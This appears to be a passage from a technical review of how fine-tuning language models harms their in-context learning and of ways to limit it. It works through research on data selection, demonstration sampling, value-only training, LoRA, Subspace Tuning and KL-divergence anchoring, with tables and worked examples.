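Here *n* is the number of tokens in the response, and *a*<sub>*h*</sub>(*t*) is the share of attention that head *h* gives to the user's text when processing response token *t*. The score is the largest share among the heads in one middle layer for each token, averaged over the response. If the largest shares for a three-token response are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.7.

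The main experiments used a cut-off of 0.6. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, scored above it, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. During fine-tuning, the researchers added a special indicator token only to instructions that scored above the cut-off. The model could then associate the token with reading the context closely. At test time, they added the token to every prompt.

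These results for Llama-2-7B list the score after ordinary instruction tuning first, then the score with the indicator. SQuAD consists of questions about a supplied passage. MT-Bench measures the quality of general answers on a ten-point scale.

| Training data | Hidden-sentence recall (%) | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
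| WizardLM | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.78 → 6.23 |

Across three models and three datasets, SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Hidden-sentence recall rose in six, stayed at 100% in two and fell in one. MT-Bench scores fell in three, including a drop of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B on ShareGPT, the dataset with the smallest share of marked examples. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the model can also associate the indicator with other features of the marked examples, especially when those examples are few and differ from the rest.

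The attention score here is safer than the one He and Hu tried to maximise, because it is used only to select data, so training does not reward the model for raising it. Selecting by attention can still pick the wrong examples, since a model may attend to a passage without needing it. None of these benchmarks tests learning from labelled demonstrations, so they cover only the part of in-context learning that relies on information in the prompt.

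### When the context contradicts what the model knows

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied a similar loss during instruction tuning. At first the models relied increasingly on the context rather than on "parametric" knowledge, which is stored in their weights, but this trend soon reversed. Goyal and colleagues report that scores on standard benchmarks kept rising during the decline, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score could easily pick one that has already become worse at following its context.

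Their explanation, as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises it, also concerns examples whose answers the model already knows. Training on many of these mostly strengthens the model's existing knowledge, and the model comes to rely on that knowledge more than on the context. The initial rise would make sense if examples that need the context produce the largest errors early on. Once the model has learned those, the examples it can answer from memory would have more influence on the weights.

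Both explanations attribute the problem to the same kind of data, but the tests measure different failures. When the hidden sentence is about an unfamiliar subject, the model has no answer from training to give instead, so missing the sentence is a failure of retrieval. Goyal and colleagues were especially interested in contexts that contradict what the model learned in training. In that case, a model may find the relevant sentence and still give the answer it learned earlier.

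A more direct fix is to train on counterfactual passages. A passage might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, with "Rome" as the correct answer to a question about its location. Answering from memory would be wrong, so the model has to use the passage. For this reason, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* adds a counterfactual dataset called ConFiQA to the training data for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. This training is useful when the documents are more reliable than the model, but it could make the model rely too much on documents that are wrong or malicious.

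Training only on context-dependent examples can also make a model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned the chatbot Vicuna-7B on such datasets. Its answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. The fall remained when the comparison included only answers of similar length, so the model's shorter answers alone do not explain it. Mixing counterfactual examples into a broader dataset is therefore safer than replacing the dataset with them, and developers should test both instruction-following and use of the context.

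### Repeated exposure to the same facts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items and wrote five questions about each. One item defines "addiplication" as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training data included the news itself, paraphrases, discussions of its implications, and questions and answers that the model had generated.

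In most runs, as a model got better at answering questions about the news from memory, it got worse at answering them with the news in its prompt. The researchers call this the "curse of overexposure". It happened with every kind of training data, but in many cases the model's score with the news in its prompt recovered with longer training.

Each news item had 1,024 training conversations, and the model trained on all of them four times, so it saw a conversation about each item more than 4,000 times. Park and colleagues suggest that this much exposure damages the model's mechanism for in-context learning, but they say their experiments cannot identify the cause. They tested the models only with the news items used in training, so it is unclear whether the models would also do worse on unrelated few-shot prompts. Each subject area had only 75 questions. At 80% accuracy, that gives a standard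 error of about 4.6 percentage points even if the questions are independent, and the true error is probably larger because there are five questions about each news item.

Format specialisation may be part of the explanation. The test asked for some reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter from A to D, and a program looked for that word. By the end of training on the news text alone, accuracy without the news in the prompt had almost always dropped to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It seems more likely that many models had stopped answering in the requested form than that they chose the tempting wrong options every time. If models in other runs also failed to follow the format, though less often, they could have lost marks on questions they understood. Counting unreadable answers separately would show whether this happened.

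Putting the news into the training prompts gives the model practice in using it, but Park and colleagues found that models trained this way learned almost nothing they could recall later when the news was not in the prompt. They call this "contextual shadowing". The loss for a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. If the news in the prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.95, the loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.05. Little error remains for training to correct, so the weights barely change.

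The developer therefore has to decide whether the trained model will get the news from its prompt or from memory. If the prompt will always include the news, the training examples can include it too. If the model must remember the news, some examples have to omit it, and the developer should test the model with and without the news in the prompt at several checkpoints. Limiting repetition is a sensible precaution, but *New News* does not establish a safe number of exposures.

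### Adding demonstrations to the training prompts

Demonstrations create the same conflict between memory and context. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a translation model and later wants to correct it by putting new translations in its prompt. The model must use a demonstration that closely matches the sentence it is translating, and otherwise rely on what it learned in training.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to choose the demonstrations for training. Their paper, *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, is the current version of *Contrast Matters*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian. Each training prompt had up to five demonstrations. They used two test sets for each language, one general and one from a specialised field such as medicine or law,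 which made 32 configurations in total.

One method picked demonstrations at random, and another picked those most similar to the sentence to translate. The proposed method, contrastive sampling, used random demonstrations in half the prompts, similar ones in a quarter, and one similar demonstration among random ones in the remaining quarter. About a tenth of the training examples also received a demonstration that paraphrased the sentence to translate.

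Malu and colleagues scored translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality, and grouped the results by how closely the best demonstration in the test prompt matched the new sentence:

| Demonstrations in training | No close match in the test prompt | Very close match in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better than the original model | Worse than the original in almost all configurations |
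| Random | Better than with similar demonstrations | Worse than with no demonstrations in training |
| Similar | Worst of the fine-tuned models | Worse than the original for almost all models and languages |
| Contrastive mixture | Competitive with the best | Among the best |

Much earlier work uses random demonstrations by default, so their poor result matters most in practice. A random demonstration seldom helps with the sentence at hand, and the model learns to ignore it. In a separate measurement during training, the model's tendency to use a closely matching demonstration fell steadily. Training with random demonstrations was worse in this respect than ordinary fine-tuning without demonstrations.

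Training with only similar demonstrations can make a model copy them indiscriminately. When a Qwen model was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, it instead repeated the translation of a demonstration about the amount of lactose in a tablet. A Llama model was asked for a Tamil translation of a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report, and it reproduced a demonstration about a fire in an Iraqi prison. The only significant word the two sentences shared was "Iraq". With contrastive training, the Llama model translated the right sentence, but it rendered the study group as journalists.

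Copying was more common in some settings than in others. In an experiment on database queries, training with similar demonstrations did no harm when the test prompt lacked a close match. The pool of examples was so small that the "most similar" demonstrations were often not very similar, so the training data still had some of the variety the model needed.

### Why the mixture works

Malu and colleagues explain the results with a very small transformer. It combines a prediction stored in its weights with the labels of the demonstrations. Let **x** be the new input and **x**<sub>*i*</sub> the input of demonstration *i*, both vectors of length 1, so that **x**<sub>*i*</sub>·**x** is 1 for identical inputs and about 0 for unrelated ones. Leaving out an extra term for the average label, demonstration *i* has the score

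*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(θ<sub>1</sub> **x**<sub>*i*</sub>·**x** + θ<sub>2</sub>).

The stored prediction has a score of 1, and the model divides each score by the total to get its weight. θ<sub>1</sub> controls how much similarity matters, and θ<sub>2</sub> controls how much weight the model gives to demonstrations in general.

Setting θ<sub>1</sub> = 20 and θ<sub>2</sub> = −10 gives the behaviour the developer wants. An unrelated demonstration has a score of *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.00005, so the model relies almost entirely on its stored prediction. A near-identical demonstration has a score of *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, so the model adopts that demonstration's label.

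Training with only random demonstrations doesn't teach the model when to use its prompt. The model can do well by making θ<sub>2</sub> very negative, and training doesn't raise θ<sub>1</sub> enough to compensate when a demonstration is a close match. With only similar demonstrations, the model can set θ<sub>1</sub> to 0 and θ<sub>2</sub> to 10, but then every demonstration, even an irrelevant one, outweighs the stored prediction. To do well on both kinds of demonstrations, the model needs a low θ<sub>2</sub> and a high θ<sub>1</sub>.

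The translation experiments don't confirm that putting one similar demonstration among random ones helps most, although in principle it should, because it forces the model to compare individual demonstrations with the new input. Malu and colleagues compared their method, contrastive sampling with some paraphrases, with a simple mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts. The mixture did just as well when the best match was weak or moderate. It did worse for very close matches, but was equivalent to contrastive sampling without the paraphrases. Varying the similarity between prompts and including some paraphrases therefore appears to matter more than mixing demonstrations within one prompt. The researchers note that ordinary "similar" demonstrations already vary in how similar they are, which may explain why the simple mixture worked so well.

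### What practice with demonstrations carries over to

The translation results concern a narrow use of demonstrations. In the test with the closest matches, the prompt contained a paraphrase of the new sentence together with the reference translation, so the model could succeed by finding that demonstration and copying its answer. That is useful for a translation service that collects corrections from users, but it doesn't show that the model can learn a new classification rule from arbitrary labels. All the translation tests also used the task the model had been trained on.

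In the ProMoT experiments, adding demonstrations to the fine-tuning data had mixed results on other tasks. When RTE was the only training task, trivia accuracy was 0.03% even with demonstrations. On the mixture of RTE and French translation, adding one demonstration to each training example raised the average on unseen tasks from 20.1 to 22.6, even without a soft prompt. Demonstrations seem to help more when the training data has more than one format. Lee and colleagues combine an auxiliary few-shot loss with limits on which weights may change.

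An experiment with small models trained on synthetic data suggests what models can learn from such practice. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on artificial facts about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute, much as a landmark has a country, a date and an architectural style. The models learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon, …", where they had to infer from the examples that the missing attribute was a country.

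Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations that covered half of the subjects. The models did well on the other half too, because they already had the facts and only needed to learn how to tell which one the prompt called for. The training demonstrations had one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, a number the researchers varied so that the models could not rely on a fixed position. The models still did well on test prompts with no filler tokens. These prompts drew on the same kinds of attribute as the training prompts, so the experiment supports transfer to new subjects and a modest change of format, but not to an entirely different task.

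## Limiting which weights may change

Besides rewriting the training data, a developer can train only part of the model, which requires no knowledge of the protected tasks. Lee and colleagues studied an attention layer simple enough to solve exactly and concluded that the value matrix is the safest part to train. Other methods limit the rank or direction of the weight change.

### Queries, keys and values

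A transformer's attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix to get the token's query, key and value. To update the last token's vector, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a token's key matches, the more of its value the layer adds. The query and key matrices therefore control which tokens the layer takes information from, and the value matrix controls what information it takes.

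In the film-review prompt, queries and keys might link the final "Sentiment:" to the labels of similar reviews, while the values carry "Positive" or "Negative" forward. Real models do this over many layers.

In the notation of *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one attention head computes

*W*<sub>v</sub>*Z* softmax(*Z*ᵀ*W*<sub>k</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>q</sub>*Z*),

where the columns of *Z* are the token vectors. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves softmax out and uses the scores directly, which makes an exact solution possible.

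### The linear model

In Lee and colleagues' model, a demonstration pairs a list of *d* numbers, **x**, with an answer *y* = θ·**x** + noise. The vector θ defines the task, and the noise has variance σ². The inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A prompt has one column for each of *n* demonstrations and one for the new input, with a zero in place of its answer.

The paper merges the query and key matrices into a single matrix **Q** and calls the value matrix **V**. Leaving out terms that are zero in every solution below, the prediction is

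*ŷ* = (1/(*n* + 1)) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (**v**<sub>21</sub>·**x**<sub>*i*</sub> + *v*<sub>22</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)(*q* + **x**<sub>*i*</sub>·**Q**<sub>11</sub>**x**).

The sum runs over all columns, including the new input's own. The first bracket is the column's value, and its weights **v**<sub>21</sub> and *v*<sub>22</sub> belong to **V**. The second bracket is the match score between that column and the new input, and *q* and **Q**<sub>11</sub> belong to **Q**.

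Pretraining on many random tasks with long prompts gives **v**<sub>21</sub> = 0, *v*<sub>22</sub> = 1, *q* = 0 and **Q**<sub>11</sub> = Σ<sup>−1</sup>. The model then averages the demonstrations' answers, each multiplied by its match score. With enough demonstrations, its prediction approaches θ·**x** and its squared error falls to σ², which no model can avoid. Without demonstrations, the only answer in the prompt is the blank, so the model predicts zero and its error is σ² + θᵀΣθ.

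### Why zero-shot training damages the match

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model on one task, θ<sub>0</sub>, using prompts without demonstrations. The prediction shrinks to

*ŷ* = (**v**<sub>21</sub>·**x**)(*q* + **x**·**Q**<sub>11</sub>**x**),

and the target is θ<sub>0</sub>·**x**. The **Q**<sub>11</sub> term makes the prediction partly cubic in **x**, but the target is linear, so training all the weights removes it. Lee and colleagues show that the error reaches its minimum, σ², at **v**<sub>21</sub> = *w*θ<sub>0</sub>, *q* = 1/*w* and **Q**<sub>11</sub> = 0, for any positive *w*.

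**Q**<sub>11</sub> also matched demonstrations to the new input. Without it, every column has the same match score, 1/*w*. As demonstrations are added, the prediction approaches zero whatever task they show, because it becomes a plain average of unrelated values. The error on a task θ therefore approaches σ² + θᵀΣθ, which is as high as the pretrained model's error with no demonstrations. On θ<sub>0</sub> itself, the fine-tuned model does worse with any number of demonstrations than with none.

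If the developer freezes **Q** and trains only **V**, the match survives. The zero-shot prediction is (**v**<sub>21</sub>·**x**)(**x**·Σ<sup>−1</sup>**x**). The second bracket varies from one input to the next, so the model can't hit the target exactly. Its best choice is **v**<sub>21</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>/(*d* + 4), which leaves a zero-shot error of σ² + 2θ<sub>0</sub>ᵀΣθ<sub>0</sub>/(*d* + 4). With many demonstrations of any task θ, and *v*<sub>22</sub> = 1, the prediction becomes

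(θ + θ<sub>0</sub>/(*d* + 4))·**x**.

The demonstrations supply θ, and the stored task adds a small bias that shrinks as *d* grows. This bias raises the few-shot error by θ<sub>0</sub>ᵀΣθ<sub>0</sub>/(*d* + 4)².

Freezing **Q** doesn't guarantee that demonstrations will improve on the zero-shot answer. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a given **Q** and *v*<sub>22</sub> = 1, zero-shot error is no higher than few-shot error exactly when **v**<sub>21</sub> lies inside a certain ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's position and size depend on the task, the noise and the number of demonstrations. Storing a task in **v**<sub>21</sub> can therefore cause a short list of demonstrations to increase error on that task.

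### A worked case

Suppose *d* = 5, Σ = **I** (the identity matrix), θ<sub>0</sub> = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a new input is **x** = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The correct answer is θ<sub>0</sub>·**x** = 1 on the fine-tuned task and −1 on the opposite task, −θ<sub>0</sub>.

After training all the weights, with *w* = 1, the zero-shot prediction is 1 × 1 = 1. After training only **V**, **v**<sub>21</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>/9 and the match score of the input with itself is **x**·**x** = 5, so the prediction is (1/9) × 5 ≈ 0.56. The table also gives the limit for a very large number of demonstrations:

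| Weights trained | No demonstrations (correct: 1) | Many demonstrations of θ<sub>0</sub> (correct: 1) | Many demonstrations of −θ<sub>0</sub> (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **V** only | 0.56 | 1.11 | −0.89 |

The model in the last row loses some zero-shot accuracy but stays close to the right answer on both tasks when it has demonstrations. The change to **V** affects only one row of the matrix, so it has rank one, and even the smallest LoRA adapter could make it.

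### The auxiliary few-shot loss

Zero-shot training does not constrain *v*<sub>22</sub>, because *v*<sub>22</sub> multiplies only the blank answer in a prompt without demonstrations. Lee and colleagues use this freedom by adding a second loss, the error on prompts with *n* demonstrations of the fine-tuned task.

In the worked case, this loss lowers *v*<sub>22</sub> from 1 to 8/9 when *n* is large. The stored ninth of θ<sub>0</sub> and the eight ninths from the demonstrations then add up to exactly 1, the right answer. On the opposite task, the stored part has the wrong sign, so the model would need a weight of 10/9 on the demonstrations to predict −1 correctly. Lowering the weight to 8/9 moves its prediction from −0.89 to −0.78, further from −1.

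For tasks of equal strength (the same θᵀΣθ), the extra error from tuning *v*<sub>22</sub> to θ<sub>0</sub> is proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two task vectors. The extra error is therefore four times as large for an opposite task (ρ = −1) as for an unrelated one (ρ = 0). By this analysis, a few-shot loss built from the insurance claims alone would mainly improve performance on few-shot prompts about insurance claims.

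The two losses also conflict. When all the weights are near their best zero-shot values, a further training step on the few-shot loss raises the zero-shot error. Lee and colleagues therefore gradually reduced the coefficient of the few-shot loss to zero during training.

### The synthetic experiments

They trained the linear model with *d* = 5, σ² = 0.1 and 20 demonstrations in each few-shot prompt. The errors on θ<sub>0</sub> matched the theory closely. These values come from the paper's formulas with its own settings:

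| Training | Zero-shot error on θ<sub>0</sub> | 20-shot error on θ<sub>0</sub> | 20-shot error on −θ<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| **V** only, zero-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| **V** only, both losses | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

A caption in the paper gives the value-only zero-shot error as 3.1, but the formula beside it gives 0.32. Training only **V**, without a few-shot loss, gave the lowest measured error on −θ<sub>0</sub> of the fine-tuned models. Models with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, behaved similarly.

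The opposite task is a severe test because it contradicts what the model has just learned, but value-only training raised the 20-shot error on it by only 0.05.

### How far linear attention stands in for a transformer

*Context Collapse* (2026) argues that linear attention is a reasonable proxy because its loss surface resembles a standard transformer's and one linear head does at least as well as two softmax heads on linear regression. Other comparisons favour softmax. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained both kinds on prompts with 40 demonstrations, and only multi-head softmax attention performed well on longer prompts. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) found that softmax did better on a difficult synthetic classification task, partly because it adapts its effective learning rate to the prompt.

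The missing softmax matters even more for the argument about **Q**. In the linear model, a zero-shot prompt is a single column. Softmax would give that column a weight of exactly 1 whatever the query and key matrices contained, so zero-shot training would not change them. Real zero-shot prompts contain many tokens, and training on them does change the query and key matrices. But the theory doesn't show that this change would erase the match between demonstrations and new inputs.

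The theory also leaves out MLP layers. In He and Hu's random-label test, training attention with the MLP layers frozen lowered the in-context gap only slightly, even though the queries and keys could still change. Lee and colleagues call their evidence from large models illustrative rather than conclusive.

### Value-only training in Qwen2.5

That evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU with worked explanations by GPT-4.1-mini. The run that the paper calls full fine-tuning used LoRA with rank 128 on the query, key and value matrices, and the other runs applied the same kind of adapter to one matrix. Lee and colleagues chose each learning rate by zero-shot accuracy on the humanities. The figures are percentages:

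| Matrices trained | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Query | 66.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Key | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Value | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Value-only training gave the largest zero-shot gain on the humanities and almost preserved few-shot accuracy in STEM. Few-shot accuracy on the humanities still fell by 2.4 points, and seven demonstrations now lowered accuracy there instead of raising it. Training only the key matrix kept more few-shot accuracy, which the theory wouldn't predict, but raised zero-shot accuracy by only 2.8 points.

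Most of these differences are small for the size of the test. The four MMLU categories had 1,000 test questions in total, or about 250 each, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.9 points. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but value-only training's 1.7-point advantage on few-shot humanities amounts to about four questions. The paper reports standard errors of at most about half a point, but these reflect only repeated runs of the same model on the same questions.

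The few-shot loss had a much larger effect on STEM, where it lowered few-shot accuracy by 6.1 points and zero-shot accuracy by 13 points compared with value-only training. A drop is consistent with the theory's result for dissimilar tasks, but the linear model predicts no change in zero-shot accuracy, so something else must also have contributed.

MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and these experiments had no wrongly labelled demonstrations. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to measuring in-context learning, Lee and colleagues kept the MMLU questions but asked which of four ranges each question's word count fell in. The original model scored 26.7% zero-shot, close to chance. With seven demonstrations, the model with only the value matrices trained scored 47.8%, and the model with all three matrices trained scored 46.6%. Both could evidently still learn from their prompts, and the difference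 between them is too small to favour either method.

### LoRA limits the rank of the change

LoRA by itself doesn't protect in-context learning. In the Qwen experiment, an adapter on all three matrices lowered few-shot accuracy in every category, and ICLGuard uses LoRA to switch off in-context learning for its blocked dataset.

The main drawback of LoRA's low rank is slower or weaker learning on hard tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming instructions. On HumanEval, full fine-tuning solved 49.7% of the problems at its best. After four passes through the data, LoRA solved 35.8% with rank 16, 41.7% with rank 64 and 49.8% with rank 256. They found that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, which may explain why the low ranks solved fewer problems.

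A higher rank also brings more forgetting. After training on the programming data, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. After training on mathematics, rank-256 LoRA gave almost no protection, scoring 0.567 against 0.559 for full fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting also differs between models. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA training on tool use left Gemma 4 E4B with about 80% of its original multiple-choice accuracy and Qwen3-4B with 61%. Neither paper's forgetting tests measure whether the model uses the labels in its demonstrations.

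Rank limits how many directions a weight change can have, but not which ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA can introduce "intruder dimensions", strong directions unlike those in the original weight matrix. At large learning rates, models with many of them forgot more than fully fine-tuned models did.

### Subspace Tuning limits the direction of the change

Subspace Tuning keeps training away from the strongest directions altogether. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, start from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix,

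*W* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>ᵀ.

Each term measures the input along the direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplies the result by σ<sub>*i*</sub> and writes it out along *u*<sub>*i*</sub>. The method protects the terms with the largest σ<sub>*i*</sub>, usually 99% of them. If *U*<sub>*k*</sub> and *V*<sub>*k*</sub> contain the protected output and input directions (*V*<sub>*k*</sub> has nothing to do with attention values), it replaces each training update Δ*W* with

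(*I* − *U*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub>ᵀ) Δ*W* (*I* − *V*<sub>*k*</sub>*V*<sub>*k*</sub>ᵀ).

The updated matrix then maps every protected input direction exactly as before, and the update adds nothing along protected output directions. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, only 41 directions remain free on each side, so the whole change fits in a 41 × 41 block of 1,681 numbers, far fewer than the 65,536 in a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Rectangular matrices leave more room for change.

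The projection has to come after the optimizer. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can push a projected gradient back into protected directions. Chavan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight short training examples. When they projected only the gradient, 69% of the weight change still ended up in protected directions. Projecting the final update kept the weight change out of those directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.13, compared with 13.0 for unrestricted training.

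A fixed set of free directions can become too restrictive, so the method can recompute the decomposition from the current weights during training. This makes it easier for the model to learn but protects the original weights less strictly.

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. General ability is the average of five benchmarks for science questions, broad knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The table averages the four runs, in per cent:

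| Method | Fine-tuned task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Sculpting | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, refresh every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

OPLoRA and Sculpting also steer training away from the leading directions. OPLoRA uses a LoRA adapter and normally protects far fewer directions. Sculpting projects the gradient and still allows changes that touch a protected direction on only one side.

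The averages don't show that the strictest version of Subspace Tuning, without refresh, did worse than the original model in two domains. It scored 72.4% on medicine, compared with 74.8% for the original model, and 77.3% on pathology, compared with 78.3%. Refreshing every 10 steps raised both scores above the original model's, but general ability fell by 9.8 points with medicine and 8.7 with pathology. The results for science were much better, with a gain of 23.8 points on the task and a loss of only 0.8 elsewhere.

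The comparison may also put ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without Subspace Tuning instead of tuning it for each method. When they varied the rate on the finance data, the highest task accuracy came from ordinary fine-tuning at the lowest rate. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ordinary fine-tuning did less damage, Subspace Tuning cut the loss of general ability after training on tool use from 11.3 to 5.6 points, but made no real difference after training on science.

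Chavan and colleagues did not measure in-context learning. Protecting the leading directions of the query and key matrices might preserve the matching that demonstrations depend on, but the benchmark scores don't show whether it does. Because the method needs no auxiliary data, it would suit the developer with the insurance claims, who would have to run the arbitrary-label test on the fine-tuned model before using it.

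## Holding the model close to its original behaviour

Subspace Tuning fixes in advance which directions in the weights may change, whereas anchoring allows changes in every direction but penalises departures from the original model. The most common penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from the original's.

### KL divergence

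Let *P*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the original model gives to possible next token *i*, and *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability from the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>/*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2 for the last film review, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

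*D* = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. In practice, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the penalty adds up or averages the result over many positions in a text.

The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the fine-tuned model first, the same example gives 0.105 nats. The difference grows when the models disagree more. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61 nats with the original first and 0.64 nats with the fine-tuned model first. Putting the original first therefore penalises the fine-tuned model more heavily for giving a low probability to an answer to which the original gave a high one.

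A fine-tuned model can prefer a different answer even when its divergence from the original is small. If the original model gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the preferred label can't change until the KL divergence (original first) reaches 0.19 nats. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it can change at 0.005 nats. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, derive an approximate version of this rule for a full vocabulary, in which the limit depends on how far the most likely token is ahead of the second. Few-shot prompts with arbitrary labels may well include many where the top labels are nearly tied, since even the original Llama-2-7B got only two thirds of them right in He and Hu's test. On such prompts, the average divergence could be low even if fine-tuning had done considerable damage.

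### What the weight of the penalty trades off

The training loss becomes

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + λ*D*,

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuned task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer also has to choose the text on which to compare the models. For example, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares them at each weight update on 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and books, which serve as auxiliary data.

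If the comparison uses the training examples themselves, the two parts of the loss conflict directly. Minimising the loss for one example, with the original model first in the divergence, gives the probabilities

*Q* = (*e* + λ*P*)/(1 + λ),

where *e* puts all its probability on the training label. Suppose the training label for a review is "Negative" and the original model gives "Negative" only 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the best compromise is 0.93. With λ = 1 it is 0.6, and with λ = 3 it is 0.4, so the model keeps giving the old answer however long it trains. The switch comes at λ = 5/3.

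Chen and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first in the KL divergence. The formula is only approximate for that order, and the compromise at λ = 1 is 0.58. They see the conflict between the penalty and the training labels as the main weakness of KL penalties in fine-tuning. Comparing the models on other text avoids this conflict, although both parts of the loss still affect the same weights.

Their experiments give little support for KL penalties. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 14 tasks and measured general ability as average accuracy on 44 benchmarks. The baseline was ordinary training with some general data included. PSFT, a KL-based method, scored higher than the baseline on general ability in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and task and lower in the other 17, with differences ranging from −1.3 to +2.3 percentage points. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a set of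 mathematics problems took 57.5 GPU-hours with PSFT and 35.2 with ordinary training.

AEGIS, proposed by Chen and colleagues, anchors margins instead of probabilities. A margin is the correct token's score minus a competing token's score, rescaled so that margins are comparable. On the general data, each margin may drift within a band around its original value. A penalty applies when a margin leaves its band or a competing token outscores the correct one. AEGIS gave higher general accuracy than ordinary training in all 42 combinations, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. None of these results measures the use of demonstrations separately from general knowledge.

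### Outputs, activations or weights

Anchoring outputs constrains only the final probabilities, and only on the text the developer chose. Two models can compute the same probabilities on that text in different ways and then give different outputs on a few-shot prompt that was in neither model's training data.

Anchoring the weights to their original values requires no text. The simplest penalty is the sum of squared changes scaled by λ, λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*,0</sub>)². Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each squared change by an estimate of that weight's importance to earlier tasks. The size of a weight change is a crude guide to its effect on behaviour, because a small change to the query and key matrices may matter more than a large change elsewhere. A strong penalty also blocks learning, and He and Hu report that their penalty left little useful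 signal from the fine-tuning data.

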